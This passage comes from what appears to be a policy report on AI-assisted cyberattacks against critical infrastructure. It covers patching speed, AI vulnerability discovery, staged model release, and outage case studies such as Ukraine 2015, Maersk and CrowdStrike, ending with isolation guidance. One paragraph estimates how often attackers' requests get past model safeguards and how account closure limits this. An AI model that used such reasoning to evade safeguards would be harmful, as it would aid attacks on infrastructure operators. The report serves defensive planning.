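Victims and investigators choose what to disclose. CISA would not tell Greig how many federal agencies had been breached, and the FBI named no victims in its December announcement. Companies that sell AI or security products report what they happen to see, and the publicity can help their business. Thefts of personal data may be overrepresented because many laws require the victim to notify the people affected, while a company that finds an intruder who has taken nothing may be able to keep quiet.

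Outages are harder to hide than intrusions, so the lack of publicly known outages from AI-assisted attacks is some evidence that few have occurred. But the cause of an outage can be hard to establish. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that several American agencies and Microsoft had widespread technology outages in the fall of 2026, and that officials attributed most of them to technical faults. Attributing every outage during a wave of attacks to the attackers would greatly exaggerate their success.

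Investigators usually have to infer that an attacker used AI. The FBI lists clues such as sudden bursts of traffic, failed requests that the attacker corrects almost at once, and new accounts that appear within seconds. Ordinary automated tools can produce some of the same patterns. Traffic from ARTEX sometimes contains the tool's name, but an attacker can change that label, and traffic from other tools never contains it. Canada's cyber agency identified servers for AI attack tools worldwide, and only about 46 percent of them were associated with ARTEX. Current frameworks are noisy and fairly easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later ones might be built for stealth.

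Anthropic had better evidence in 2025 because the hackers used its service, where it could see what they asked Claude to do. No developer has such records when attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers. As open-weight models improve, the public may therefore learn less about attackers' use of AI, even if that use increases.

The largest gap in the record of observed attacks is pre-positioning, which the FBI lists in its cyber strategy among the activities of state-sponsored hackers. If one of them used AI to enter a power company's network undetected in October and has done nothing there since, no count of incidents includes the intrusion. There could be zero or hundreds of such intrusions, so an operator cannot treat the absence of reports as evidence that its own network is clean.

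Field reports also arrive late. On November 3, British officials said that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief*, also from November, predicts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure "within two years." On November 24, the NCSC announced that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. Operators who waited for that announcement lost at least two months of a capability lag of only 4 to 7 months.

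## What patching, access limits and basic security still prevent

Prevention still matters when planning for successful attacks. Britain's NCSC judged that good practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw in the fall of 2026. How much prevention achieves depends largely on how quickly someone can fix a flaw, and fixing one in a web browser is far quicker than fixing one in a pump controller.

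### The race between patches and attacks

Mandiant, Google's incident response company, tracks the average time between a patch's release and the first exploitation of the flaw it fixes. This was 63 days in 2018–19, 32 days in 2021–22 and 5 days in 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. It fell to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means exploitation began, on average, before the patch was released.

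Patching is still useful, because an average of −7 days can include flaws that attackers exploited long after the patch. For example, the average would be −7 days if they exploited four flaws 30 days before the patch and a fifth 85 days after it. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, which seem to be the great majority. One analysis tracked 2,203 serious flaws in industrial products and found only 29 in CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers have used, according to Weekly Voice's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation*, a reprinted press release.

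Mandiant's figure also measures only when a flaw is first exploited. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before patches came out in late July, and three more did so afterwards. Prompt patching could have kept out those three. Like those three groups, the AI-assisted attackers the NCSC observed exploited no new weaknesses.

Most organizations patch too slowly to stop even attackers who are late to exploit a flaw. Verizon's annual breach study found that organizations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully in 2025, up from 32 days a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. They fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalog, down from 38 percent. Even strong programs leave 60 to 70 percent of cases open after a week, according to CISO Platform.

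The reason may be the number of flaws more than neglect. The median organization had 16 of the catalog's flaws to patch in 2025, compared with 11 in 2024. Multiplying each number by that year's share of completed fixes gives about four flaws fixed each year. This rough calculation suggests that organizations patched as fast as before while the list grew. AI is now lengthening the list further, and The Record reports that the NCSC has told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave."

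### Patching operational technology

These figures mostly describe office IT, and patching is even slower in OT. A survey by SANS, a security training organization, found that only 34 percent of industrial security teams apply vendor-approved patches on a schedule that engineers have tested and set.

TXOne Networks, which sells OT security products, surveyed 150 executives for its 2024 report and found that 85 percent of organizations did not patch regularly and that most installed patches quarterly or less often, according to SecurityWeek's *Organizations Still Not Patching OT Due to Disruption Concerns*. In TXOne's later survey, *From Visibility to Action*, 90 percent said they patched frequently or very frequently, but the figure for coverage was only 24 percent. Plants may be updating the machines they can easily reach and leaving the rest.

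Many OT flaws have no patch. In 2025, 26 percent of security advisories for industrial equipment offered none, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. Weekly Voice's analysis found that 45 percent of advisories recommended a hardware upgrade, which for a plant means a construction project.

### The FBI's case against quarterly patching

Colleen Ferranti, an FBI cyber official, told a conference in September 2026 that "we no longer can essentially do the quarterly patching." She wants organizations to patch continuously, starting with the flaws that pose the greatest risk (Starks, 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*).

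SecureWorld reports a median of 24 days between the disclosure of an industrial flaw and the publication of exploit code. If disclosures fall evenly through the year and each comes with a patch, a plant that patches every 91 days will still have about three-quarters of the flaws unpatched 24 days after disclosure. Monthly patching would cut that to about a fifth.

But patches can cause outages too. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, points out that a failed attack does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad patch can cause the disruption the defender wanted to prevent. He concludes that a person still has to weigh each defensive action, so defenders cannot automate as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). If each update had a 1 percent chance of stopping a controller, a plant that patched quarterly would have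 about a 4 percent chance of at least one stoppage a year, and one that patched weekly would have about a 41 percent chance.

Patching by risk is a reasonable compromise. The FBI recommends ranking flaws by the access they would give an attacker instead of relying only on standard severity scores, according to CircleID's *FBI Calls for Faster Cyber Defenses as AI Accelerates Attacks*. Those scores are also unreliable. SecureWorld reports that they were wrong in 25 percent of the industrial advisories. A water utility might patch the server that staff use to log in from home within hours, but wait until the next maintenance shutdown to patch a controller with no outside connection.

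### What AI does for defenders

AI can also help defenders find and fix software flaws. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse) for flaws that the organizers had planted. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems together found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

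Anthropic tried something similar on a much larger scale in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could fix their software before attackers had comparable models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

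Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

Far fewer of these flaws had fixes. The table uses Anthropic's figures as of May 22, 2026, except for the count of flaws of all severities, which Coopersmith quoted from the company's public dashboard in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

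| Where the flaws were | Found or reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, planted flaws | 54 | 43 | 80% |
| Mozilla's Firefox 150 browser | 271 | 271 | 100% |
| Open-source projects, serious flaws | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Open-source projects, all severities | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |

The Firefox figure is 100 percent partly because Mozilla reported only the flaws it had found and fixed. The open-source figures are low partly because Anthropic measured them early in the 90 days that developers usually get before a flaw becomes public, and because some developers fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic also acknowledges a real bottleneck, since volunteers maintain many of these projects and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Companies using another Anthropic tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

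Outsiders have had trouble checking these results. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, found 40 public records that credited Anthropic's researchers and only one that explicitly credited Glasswing. Anthropic says it withholds details until users have installed the patches. That is sensible, but it means the public must mostly take the word of Anthropic and its partners for the total of 10,000. The Firefox fixes and the outside reviews are better evidence than that total.

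A patch protects a device only once it is installed. Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, encryption software used in billions of devices. The flaw now has a patch, but many of those devices will stay vulnerable until their makers pass it on and their owners install it.

Small operators may also lack the staff to use such tools. David Mussington, a former senior CISA official, complains in HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* (2026) that Project Glasswing "protects the protected" and that its launch partners included no small water utilities, rural electric cooperatives or regional hospitals. Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, but a utility without a security team would still need someone to act on the findings.

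### Limiting who can use the models

Glasswing depends on staged release, in which a developer gives a dangerous model to trusted defenders before anyone else. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organizations, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with strict safeguards and offered less restricted versions to vetted defenders.

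The delay is useful if defenders use it to make repairs, as Mozilla did, but it can be shorter than developers expect. Anthropic had predicted that a rival would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview within about a month, completing The Last Ones in two of ten runs, compared with three for Mythos Preview. OpenAI restricted its model too, so criminals did not get the capability immediately. By the end of the year, however, an open-weight model had matched the later Mythos 5.

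Developers also monitor how customers use their models and can close the accounts of those who misuse them, which makes up for some of the weakness of automatic refusals. If each request had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, the rate in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, an attacker who made ten requests would have a 59 percent chance of at least one success. Closing the account after three requests would cut that to 23 percent, although the attacker could open or steal another account. Monitoring exposed the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, but only after the hackers had broken into some of their targets. Developers also cannot monitor open-weight models that attackers run themselves.

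Mussington writes that in May 2026 the Trump administration proposed a mandatory government review of AI models before release, based on how the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Such a review could catch weak safeguards and give defenders more time. If it kept a capability from attackers for three extra months, the hypothetical electricity company could finish training its crews even with a capability lag at the short end of AISI's range.

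Mussington thinks a review of this kind targets the wrong thing, because an AI model's hacking ability also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model tools and organizes its work. He cites AgentFlow, a project in which researchers used a harness with a mid-tier open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser, two of them critical. Restricting Mythos would not have prevented this. The example argues strongly against relying on vetting, but less strongly against vetting itself, because finding flaws is only part of an attack and the restricted models were better at completing whole attacks.

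He proposes that reviewers test models with good harnesses, and that governments move from monitoring to active defense once models can complete four of the seven steps in a standard attack on industrial systems. In May he put their average at 1.3 steps. The same month, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's industrial range in three of ten runs. Any such trigger requires frequent testing of models, or it may go off after the capability has spread.

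No American review can bind a Chinese developer or a foreign intelligence service, so access limits mostly delay criminals.

### What good practice would have prevented

The NCSC judged on November 24 that best practice can prevent "nearly everything" it had seen, Martin reported. It found that the attack tools gave a typical attacker no new capability but worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes.

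Other investigators largely agree. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that the vast majority of successful intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 still came from basic human and organizational failures. Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director of the FBI's cyber division, told Starks that attention to the basics would prevent anything AI was doing.

Even perfect patching would not stop most intrusions, since Mandiant found that attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in only 32 percent of them. Another 11 percent began with a deceptive phone call, often to persuade staff to reveal or reset a password. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, makes a stolen password less useful, though some callers persuade staff to reset that second proof too.

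The NCSC's judgment is limited to attacks that somebody noticed, and those attacks used noisy tools. Mandiant found that espionage intrusions in 2025 went undetected for a median of 122 days. At that median, an intrusion that began on September 1, 2026, would be detected on January 1, 2027, more than a month after the NCSC published its judgment.

It also describes attackers who mostly used cheap open-weight models. A week later, the NCSC responded to GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy, which followed many security best practices. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its security standards. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach the newest models' current level in 2027, so Bilnoski's prediction that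 the same basic measures would keep working for the next 18 months, until early 2028, looks optimistic.

### Where the next dollar should go

The NCSC advises organizations to first disconnect everything that does not need to be online, then patch what remains within hours and monitor it continuously. Next, they should replace or remove old systems that they cannot scan, patch or monitor, and assume until then that attackers may already be inside them. The third priority is stronger logins, tested backups and practice at responding to incidents.

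In the breach model, cutting the attempts that reach a utility from 5,000 to 100 a year lowers its expected loss by about 90 percent, which supports starting with basic security. Disconnecting a controller or changing its factory-set password may take a technician one afternoon, less work than most fallbacks require.

Officials who put prevention first, such as Bilnoski and the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, argue that too much of this easy work remains undone. According to Computer Weekly, Horne said the NCSC had managed 200 incidents affecting British infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026. He also said that attackers in a future conflict would exploit the weaknesses organizations tolerate today. Prevention also stops data theft, which no fallback can undo.

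Officials who put continuity first, such as Joseph Alm at the US Department of Homeland Security, start from the systems that nobody can fix in time, and they also have determined attackers in mind. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that Horne attributes three-quarters of these attacks to states. A criminal blocked by basic security may move on to another victim, but a state that wants access to a particular power grid will keep looking for a way in.

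The two camps disagree less about facts than about which systems they are picturing. The table shows how the answer changes with the equipment.

| System | Who can fix a flaw | Where to spend first |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | The maker, which sends the update straight to users | Prevention |
| Modern cloud software | The provider, once for all its customers | Prevention, with a plan for the provider's own outages |
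| Office computers and remote-access servers | The organization's own staff | Prevention, starting with whatever faces the internet |
| Old industrial controller | The vendor and the plant together, if a patch exists | Disconnection from the internet, then manual operation |
| Medical device | The manufacturer, after which the hospital must take the device out of use to update it | A separate network, then spare devices and manual procedures |

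Old controllers and medical devices still need some prevention, and recovery depends on it too. Kutscher reports that ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment, now deliberately destroy backups, leaving victims to pay or rebuild. In one case attackers wiped millions of backup files from cloud storage. If a utility lets its office network's administrators delete backups, an intruder who takes over one of their accounts can delete them too.

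Securing a plant's ordinary computers can protect equipment that nobody can patch. Attackers often reach a controller through one of these computers, such as the server that a contractor uses to log in remotely. The plant can patch that server now, even if the controller will never receive another update.

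## Case reports of outages: what decided how long services stayed down

Recovery from an outage can be measured by when customers get the service back or by when the computers behind it work normally again. In past outages, the gap between the two has been as long as a year, and it depended mostly on what staff could do without the computers.

### Restoring power by hand

On December 23, 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors within half an hour and opened circuit breakers remotely. About 225,000 customers lost power. One distributor lost 30 substations for about three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by SANS and the electricity industry's information-sharing center, E-ISAC.

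After the first cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, power returned everywhere within about six hours, even though the attackers had prepared to slow repairs. They wiped workstations, ruined devices that carry commands to substations, interfered with backup power and flooded a call center with thousands of calls so customers could not report outages. Phil Tonkin, a former grid engineer, writes in Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* that engineers already planned for failed relays, lost communications and operators' mistakes, but the attack made them plan for an adversary who causes such failures all at once.

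Crews in Ukraine worked around the damage by restoring power manually. Lee and Conway, in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack*, attribute the quick recovery largely to operators who still knew how to run the grid by hand and were used to ordinary equipment failures. Restoring the distributors' automation took almost a year, more than a thousand times as long as restoring power, and a bad storm during that year would have required the same crews.

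The attackers struck again on December 17, 2016, and cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for about an hour, according to lecture notes from LMU (2026). This time they probably used malware that could open the breakers itself. Lee and Conway write that the attackers could do in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes the year before. The outage was still shorter than the one in 2015. Crews again restored power by hand, and the attack focused on a single transmission substation, according to E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017).

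Manual switching could have made the second attack much worse. Before crews restored power, the malware also tried to disable equipment that protects the grid from electrical faults. If manual switching had then caused physical damage, the outage might have lasted months, according to a Dragos analysis quoted by Kovacs in SecurityWeek. Dragos was unsure the attack would have caused such damage, because the grid has other safeguards. Still, crews who close breakers by hand also need a way to check that it is safe.

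### Copies that the attack could not reach

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian tax software to about 7,000 companies. One was the Danish shipping company Maersk, which lost the systems that ran its port terminals. Maersk's chief executive said affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days, but the company's Los Angeles terminal stayed closed from June 27 to July 1 (Los Angeles Times, *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations*, 2017). Smith (2017) reported in Fortune that online bookings resumed on June 30 and key applications on July 3. Business was back to normal after about two weeks.

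Maersk installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. The company's chairman said this would normally take six months.

Maersk's recovery depended partly on luck. The malware had ruined its domain controllers, the servers that hold a company's directory of users and control who can log in, and the company had no backups of them. According to The Cipher Brief, staff found one intact copy in Ghana, where a power cut had knocked the server offline just before the malware spread. Without that copy, they might have had to recreate the directory from scratch.

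Maersk employees kept cargo moving in the meantime with WhatsApp messages and Post-it notes. Volumes fell by only 20 percent over the ten days, the chairman said in iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*. On the resilience-loss measure, that is a loss of 200 percent-days, compared with 1,000 for a complete stop. The attack still cost Maersk $250 million to $300 million, according to the annual report quoted in FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*.

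Around 7 a.m. on December 29, 2025, during freezing weather, attackers stopped and password-locked several controllers at a Polish plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. About half an hour later, staff began resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading the programs from backups. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, by Poland's national cyber response team, CERT Polska, reports that the outage at the plant was short and that customers lost no heat or electricity.

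The staff were working while the attackers were still inside the network, where they stayed until about 10:10. The published account does not explain why the attackers did not stop the controllers again. Resetting the controllers also erased their logs, and investigators needed more than three months to reconstruct the attack. The attackers had come in from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that connected equipment at both sites. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) warns that the misconfiguration they used was common in Poland and is probably widespread elsewhere. A quick recovery at one plant can therefore delay the warning that other plants need. Spare controllers would help, because staff could install them and keep the originals for investigators.

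Ireland's public health service recovered much more slowly. A criminal gang encrypted most of the service's computers on May 14, 2021, eight weeks after first getting in, and the service shut down the rest as a precaution. Hospitals kept emergency care going with pen and paper but canceled many appointments and lost access to records and scans. The gang handed over a decryption key after six days, without payment, but the service did not finish decrypting its servers until September 21. The consulting firm PwC, which reviewed the attack for the health service, could not establish whether the service would have recovered everything from its backups without that key. The health service expected the recovery to cost about €100 million.

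The Irish recovery took about thirteen times as long as Maersk's rebuild, partly because the health service had many old systems and no tested plan for the order in which to restore them. An intact copy of the data shortens a rebuild only if staff know what to restore first.

### Dependence on the office network

An attack on office computers can stop production, though operators of pipelines and factories often assume it won't. In May 2021, ransomware hit the IT systems of Colonial Pipeline, a major supplier of fuel to the American East Coast. According to *Threats Happen; Consequences Don’t Have to*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the company shut down its operational technology (OT) because it did not know how far the malware had spread. The pipeline stopped for six days, and drivers lined up for gasoline.

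CSIS argues that an analog way to run the pipeline, even at reduced capacity, would have made the outage much less damaging. Colonial had some ability to do this, and ran one line under manual control for a limited time. But it might not have needed to shut down if it had been able to show quickly that the malware could not reach its OT. Separating the IT and OT networks shortens an outage only if staff trust the separation enough to keep operating. Colonial also paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, but the pipeline was still down for six days.

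After ransomware struck the office computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum producer, in March 2019, its smelters kept running with more manual work than usual. The division that shapes aluminum into parts for customers did worse, because workers there needed the computers to see what each customer had ordered. Its output fell to about half of normal and recovered to between 70 and 80 percent after a week, except in one unit that had almost stopped. Experienced workers, some reportedly called back from retirement, helped colleagues run machines from paper instructions. Hydro refused to pay the ransom and restored its systems from backups over the following months, at a total cost of roughly $70 million.

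Plants therefore need their own copies of essential information as well as separate networks. A furnace with no connection to the office network can still stop if the only list of orders is on an office server. A printed list, updated daily, would have greatly helped some of Hydro's plants.

The attackers who stopped the Polish heat plant also hit about 30 wind and solar sites the same day. They damaged the equipment that let grid operators monitor and control the sites remotely, but the sites kept generating power because they did not need constant instructions from outside. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* adds that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too, but that losing all of the sites would not have destabilized the Polish grid.

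Prevention, by contrast, protected a larger heat plant that serves nearly half a million customers. Attackers had been exploring its network for months when they launched data-wiping malware on more than 100 machines. Security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped the malware, so the plant avoided the rebuild that the smaller one had to begin.

### Millions of identical repairs

The most widespread of these outages was an accident. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled flights, hospitals postponed procedures and some emergency call centers lost their computer systems.

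CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not start up to receive the correction. Technicians had to restart them in a special mode and delete a file, often in person. At 15 minutes each, repairing every computer would have taken about 2.1 million hours of work. CrowdStrike reported that about 97 percent of the affected systems were back after six days and 99 percent after ten.

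After the same fault, most large American airlines were close to normal within two or three days, but Delta needed about five. It canceled about 7,000 flights and estimated its losses at $500 million. Delta said its program for matching crews with flights could not catch up with the backlog. A recovery time objective that measured only the time until computers restarted would have left out most of that disruption.

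### The outages side by side

The table gives separate times for how long the service and the systems took to return. The service time is zero where the operator kept the service running.

| Outage | What failed | Service lost | Service back | Systems back | What decided the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Remote control at three electricity distributors | Power for 225,000 customers | Within 6 hours | Almost a year | Crews switched by hand |
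| Ukraine, 2016 | One transmission substation | About a fifth of Kyiv's power | About 1 hour | Not published | Crews switched by hand and the equipment survived |
| Maersk, 2017 | Most office and terminal IT | Cargo handling at some ports | About 2 to 4 days | 10 days to 2 weeks | Manual work and one surviving directory |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Office IT | About half of one division's output | Mostly within a week | Months | Manual production and backups |
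| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Office IT | Fuel deliveries | 6 days | Not published | Doubt about whether OT was safe |
| Irish health service, 2021 | Most IT | Appointments, records, scans | Gradually, over weeks | About 4 months | Old systems and no tested order for restoring them |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | 8.5 million Windows computers | Flights, medical procedures and more | Hours to 5 days | About 10 days | Repairs by hand and backlogs |
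| Polish wind and solar sites, 2025 | Remote control at about 30 sites | None | 0 | Not published | Sites could run without remote commands |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Controllers | None for customers | 0 | Described only as a short outage | Quick staff and program backups |

Five preparations recur in the case reports. Manual control and staff who knew the old procedures shortened the loss of service, sometimes to hours. Trusted offline copies and spare equipment sped up rebuilding. Separating IT from OT left staff with less to shut down or rebuild.

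The evidence for manual control is the strongest, because it worked in electricity, shipping and manufacturing, and after attacks by both criminals and states. The evidence for offline copies is almost as good. The evidence for spare equipment is the weakest, because few reports include how long anyone waited for parts, but spares clearly matter in some cases. The attackers in Poland damaged one controller so badly that a factory reset could not restore it, and the Ukrainian distributors had devices that nobody could repair.

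Manual control and offline copies also work best together. The Ukrainian distributors could tolerate almost a year without automation only because crews could do the same work by hand. A plant that can run manually for three days needs to be able to rebuild its systems from offline copies in less time than that.

### Missing and misleading cases

These outages are not a random sample and probably leave out many successes. In July 2026, attackers cut off remote monitoring of the water and sewer systems in Alpena Township, Michigan, but service continued. The small specialist site DysruptionHub covered the attack in *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack*, the kind of report that national media have little reason to run. Companies are also reluctant to publish such accounts. After the Maersk attack, an analyst at the research firm Gartner told the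 Los Angeles Times that utilities and gas companies are among the most secretive victims.

Some operators do not know that they were attacked. The smaller Polish heat plant at first blamed its shutdown on a contractor's mistake and reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. If the plant had been the only target, the best example of a rebuild in the table might have been recorded as a contractor's mistake. Lee and Conway, who both work in OT security, have seen other operators who cannot tell whether an attack caused an outage because they had not recorded the traffic on their control networks.

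E-ISAC and SANS write that industrial operators also often wrongly blame malware for ordinary breakdowns, so the SANS team at first doubted the Ukrainian government's account of the 2015 attack.

The cases also lack a proper comparison group. Maersk had a surviving directory, a large budget and employees willing to improvise, and we can't isolate how much each one helped. The airlines in 2024 offer a better comparison because they faced the same fault in the same week, but they differed in size, software and number of affected computers. The cases support the claim that the five preparations help, but they aren't enough to estimate how many hours each one saves.

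AI had almost no part in these outages. The closest connection is a data-wiping script that the attackers in Poland used against a manufacturer on the same day. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote one of the script's functions, partly because the comments made no sense. The function was meant to save time by overwriting only parts of each file, but it was slower than overwriting the whole file.

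These cases may also overstate how well manual control would work in future, because the skills it depends on are disappearing. Ukraine's operators in 2015 and Hydro's veterans in 2019 had learned to work without the automation. In 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that about a third of American water operators could retire within ten years. Their replacements may never have run a plant by hand, so a utility whose staff could do so in 2020 may not be able to rely on it in 2030.

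### Faster and simultaneous attacks

Most of these attacks moved at human speed and hit a few operators. AI could make such attacks faster and let one group attack many operators at once, and these two changes would have different effects.

Attack speed mostly weakens defenses that depend on interrupting the attacker, since nobody can react usefully in 45 seconds. It doesn't change how long a crew takes to drive to the substation afterwards, so manual control and an offline copy should hold up fairly well against speed alone. The faster Ukrainian attack led to the shorter outage, but this is weak evidence because its target was smaller.

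A fast attacker is more dangerous if they can return, because the rebuild may never finish. This could happen if a rebuild takes six hours and the attacker needs three to get back in and stop the controllers again. The Polish staff succeeded with attackers still in their network, but planners should not count on that. Isolation has to come before the rebuild, even when it adds an hour to the outage.

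Simultaneous attacks put the most strain on help that operators share. Lee and Conway note that thousands of American utilities share contractors for basic IT support. They also warn that operators now use more of the same equipment, whereas infrastructure was once so varied that attackers had to tailor each attack. Common equipment lets an attacker reuse one tool at many sites, and many victims will then need the same spare part.

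Victims would have to queue for parts, as they would for the contractor in the shared-supplier example. If attackers ruin one controller at each of 300 plants and the manufacturer can ship ten replacements a week, the last plant waits 30 weeks. A fallback designed to last a month would fail long before then.

NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update give some idea of what happens when many organizations fail together. Maersk rebuilt in ten days while thousands of other companies were in trouble, but it could afford tens of thousands of new computers. A rural water utility would have less money and less influence with suppliers. The CrowdStrike repair was simple, the company published it quickly, and nobody was trying to undo it. Even so, recovery took days because so many computers needed attention.

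A smaller case from November 2026 is more encouraging. A dispatch system shared by agencies across Vermont went offline after a possible cyber incident, and several police departments lost online reporting. Dispatchers switched to backup procedures, and state officials said 911 was unaffected, according to DysruptionHub's *Possible cyber incident disrupts CrossWind dispatch system in Vermont* (2026). The agencies all lost the same system at once, but each had its own fallback and did not have to wait for the others to recover.

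Local fallbacks can still fail together if they depend on another service. Crews who switch substations by hand need phones or radios, fuel for their trucks and passable roads. The attackers in Ukraine targeted a call center and backup power at the same time as the breakers. If a wider attack also took down the phone network, crews could still close every breaker by hand, but they would be unsure which one to close next.

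## Engineering guidance: isolating vital systems and rebuilding them

Maersk and Norsk Hydro improvised much of their recovery. CI Fortify, a government guidance program that began in Australia, is meant to help operators build the same abilities before an attack. It is the most developed technical version of operational resilience as a policy target, and its two main parts are isolating vital systems and rebuilding them.

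### How CI Fortify developed

*CI Fortify* (2025), by the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, sets two goals for operators. The first is to be able to isolate vital operational technology (OT), and the systems that support it, from the internet and all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services. The second is to be able to rebuild those systems completely. A system is vital only if a critical service depends on it, and critical services are those that people need to survive or that support national security and economic stability. A power company's billing software is therefore not vital, even if the company would lose a lot of money without it.

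The agency did not explain why it chose three months, but that length rules out many ordinary stopgaps. A plant can postpone maintenance or run on its stock of chemicals for a week, but probably not for three months. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Critical Infrastructure Resilience and Escalated Threat Navigation initiative*, a similar program launched in April 2026, also tells operators to prepare for up to three months.

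CISA's version followed in May. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict their phone, internet and service providers will be unreliable and that attackers "will have some access to the OT network." This is harsher than the sample assumption for the electricity company, in which the attacker starts in the office network. CISA wants operators to be able to work in isolation for "weeks to months."

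The most detailed guide, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), came out on July 28, the day after the attacks on Minnesota's water systems. It is joint advice from agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, and deals mainly with isolation.

### Six steps to a tested plan

The hypothetical electricity company with 40 substations could follow the six steps of the joint advice. It would first list the smallest set of systems that can deliver power, such as the control room's software, the substation controllers and the links between them.

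Next, the company would identify its critical customers, perhaps a hospital, a water plant and a military base, and set a target in megawatts for the minimum power it has to deliver to them while isolated. CISA's Nick Andersen told reporters that an energy utility can favor one customer over another when capacity falls, but that water systems don't work that way, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

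The third step is to group machines by how critical and how exposed to attack they are, so that a substation controller never shares a network zone with a visiting contractor's laptop. The company would then map every connection between its vital systems and anything else, including office computers, vendors' remote access, cloud services, neighboring utilities and phone company lines that carry its data. The agencies recommend recording who owns each connection, what information crosses it, how long the company can do without it and whom to call in an emergency.

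Once it has this map, the company can build the points where it will disconnect, then write and test a plan for using them. The agencies advise keeping a paper copy of the plan, since staff may be unable to open a file on a network they have just cut off. They also recommend periodic tests that isolate all vital systems together, because partial tests can miss a dependency. For example, two control centers might each get the time through the other's outside link. Each would pass a test on its own, but both would lose the time if isolated together.

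### Separation, isolation and hidden dependencies

Physical separation means the control network shares no active equipment, such as switches, routers or servers, with any other network. Isolation is the ability to disconnect the control network and keep the plant operating. A plant needs separation first, because if one switch carries both office and control traffic, turning it off to stop an attacker also stops the plant. Even a fully separate control network may not work in isolation if operators get each day's production schedule through a link from the office.

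Operators can divide a network more cheaply by using software settings on shared equipment. The agencies consider this "minimally effective" and acceptable only as an interim measure, because an attacker who takes over the equipment can change the settings. AI makes this concern more serious, since the attackers in the FBI's December warning exploited minor configuration mistakes.

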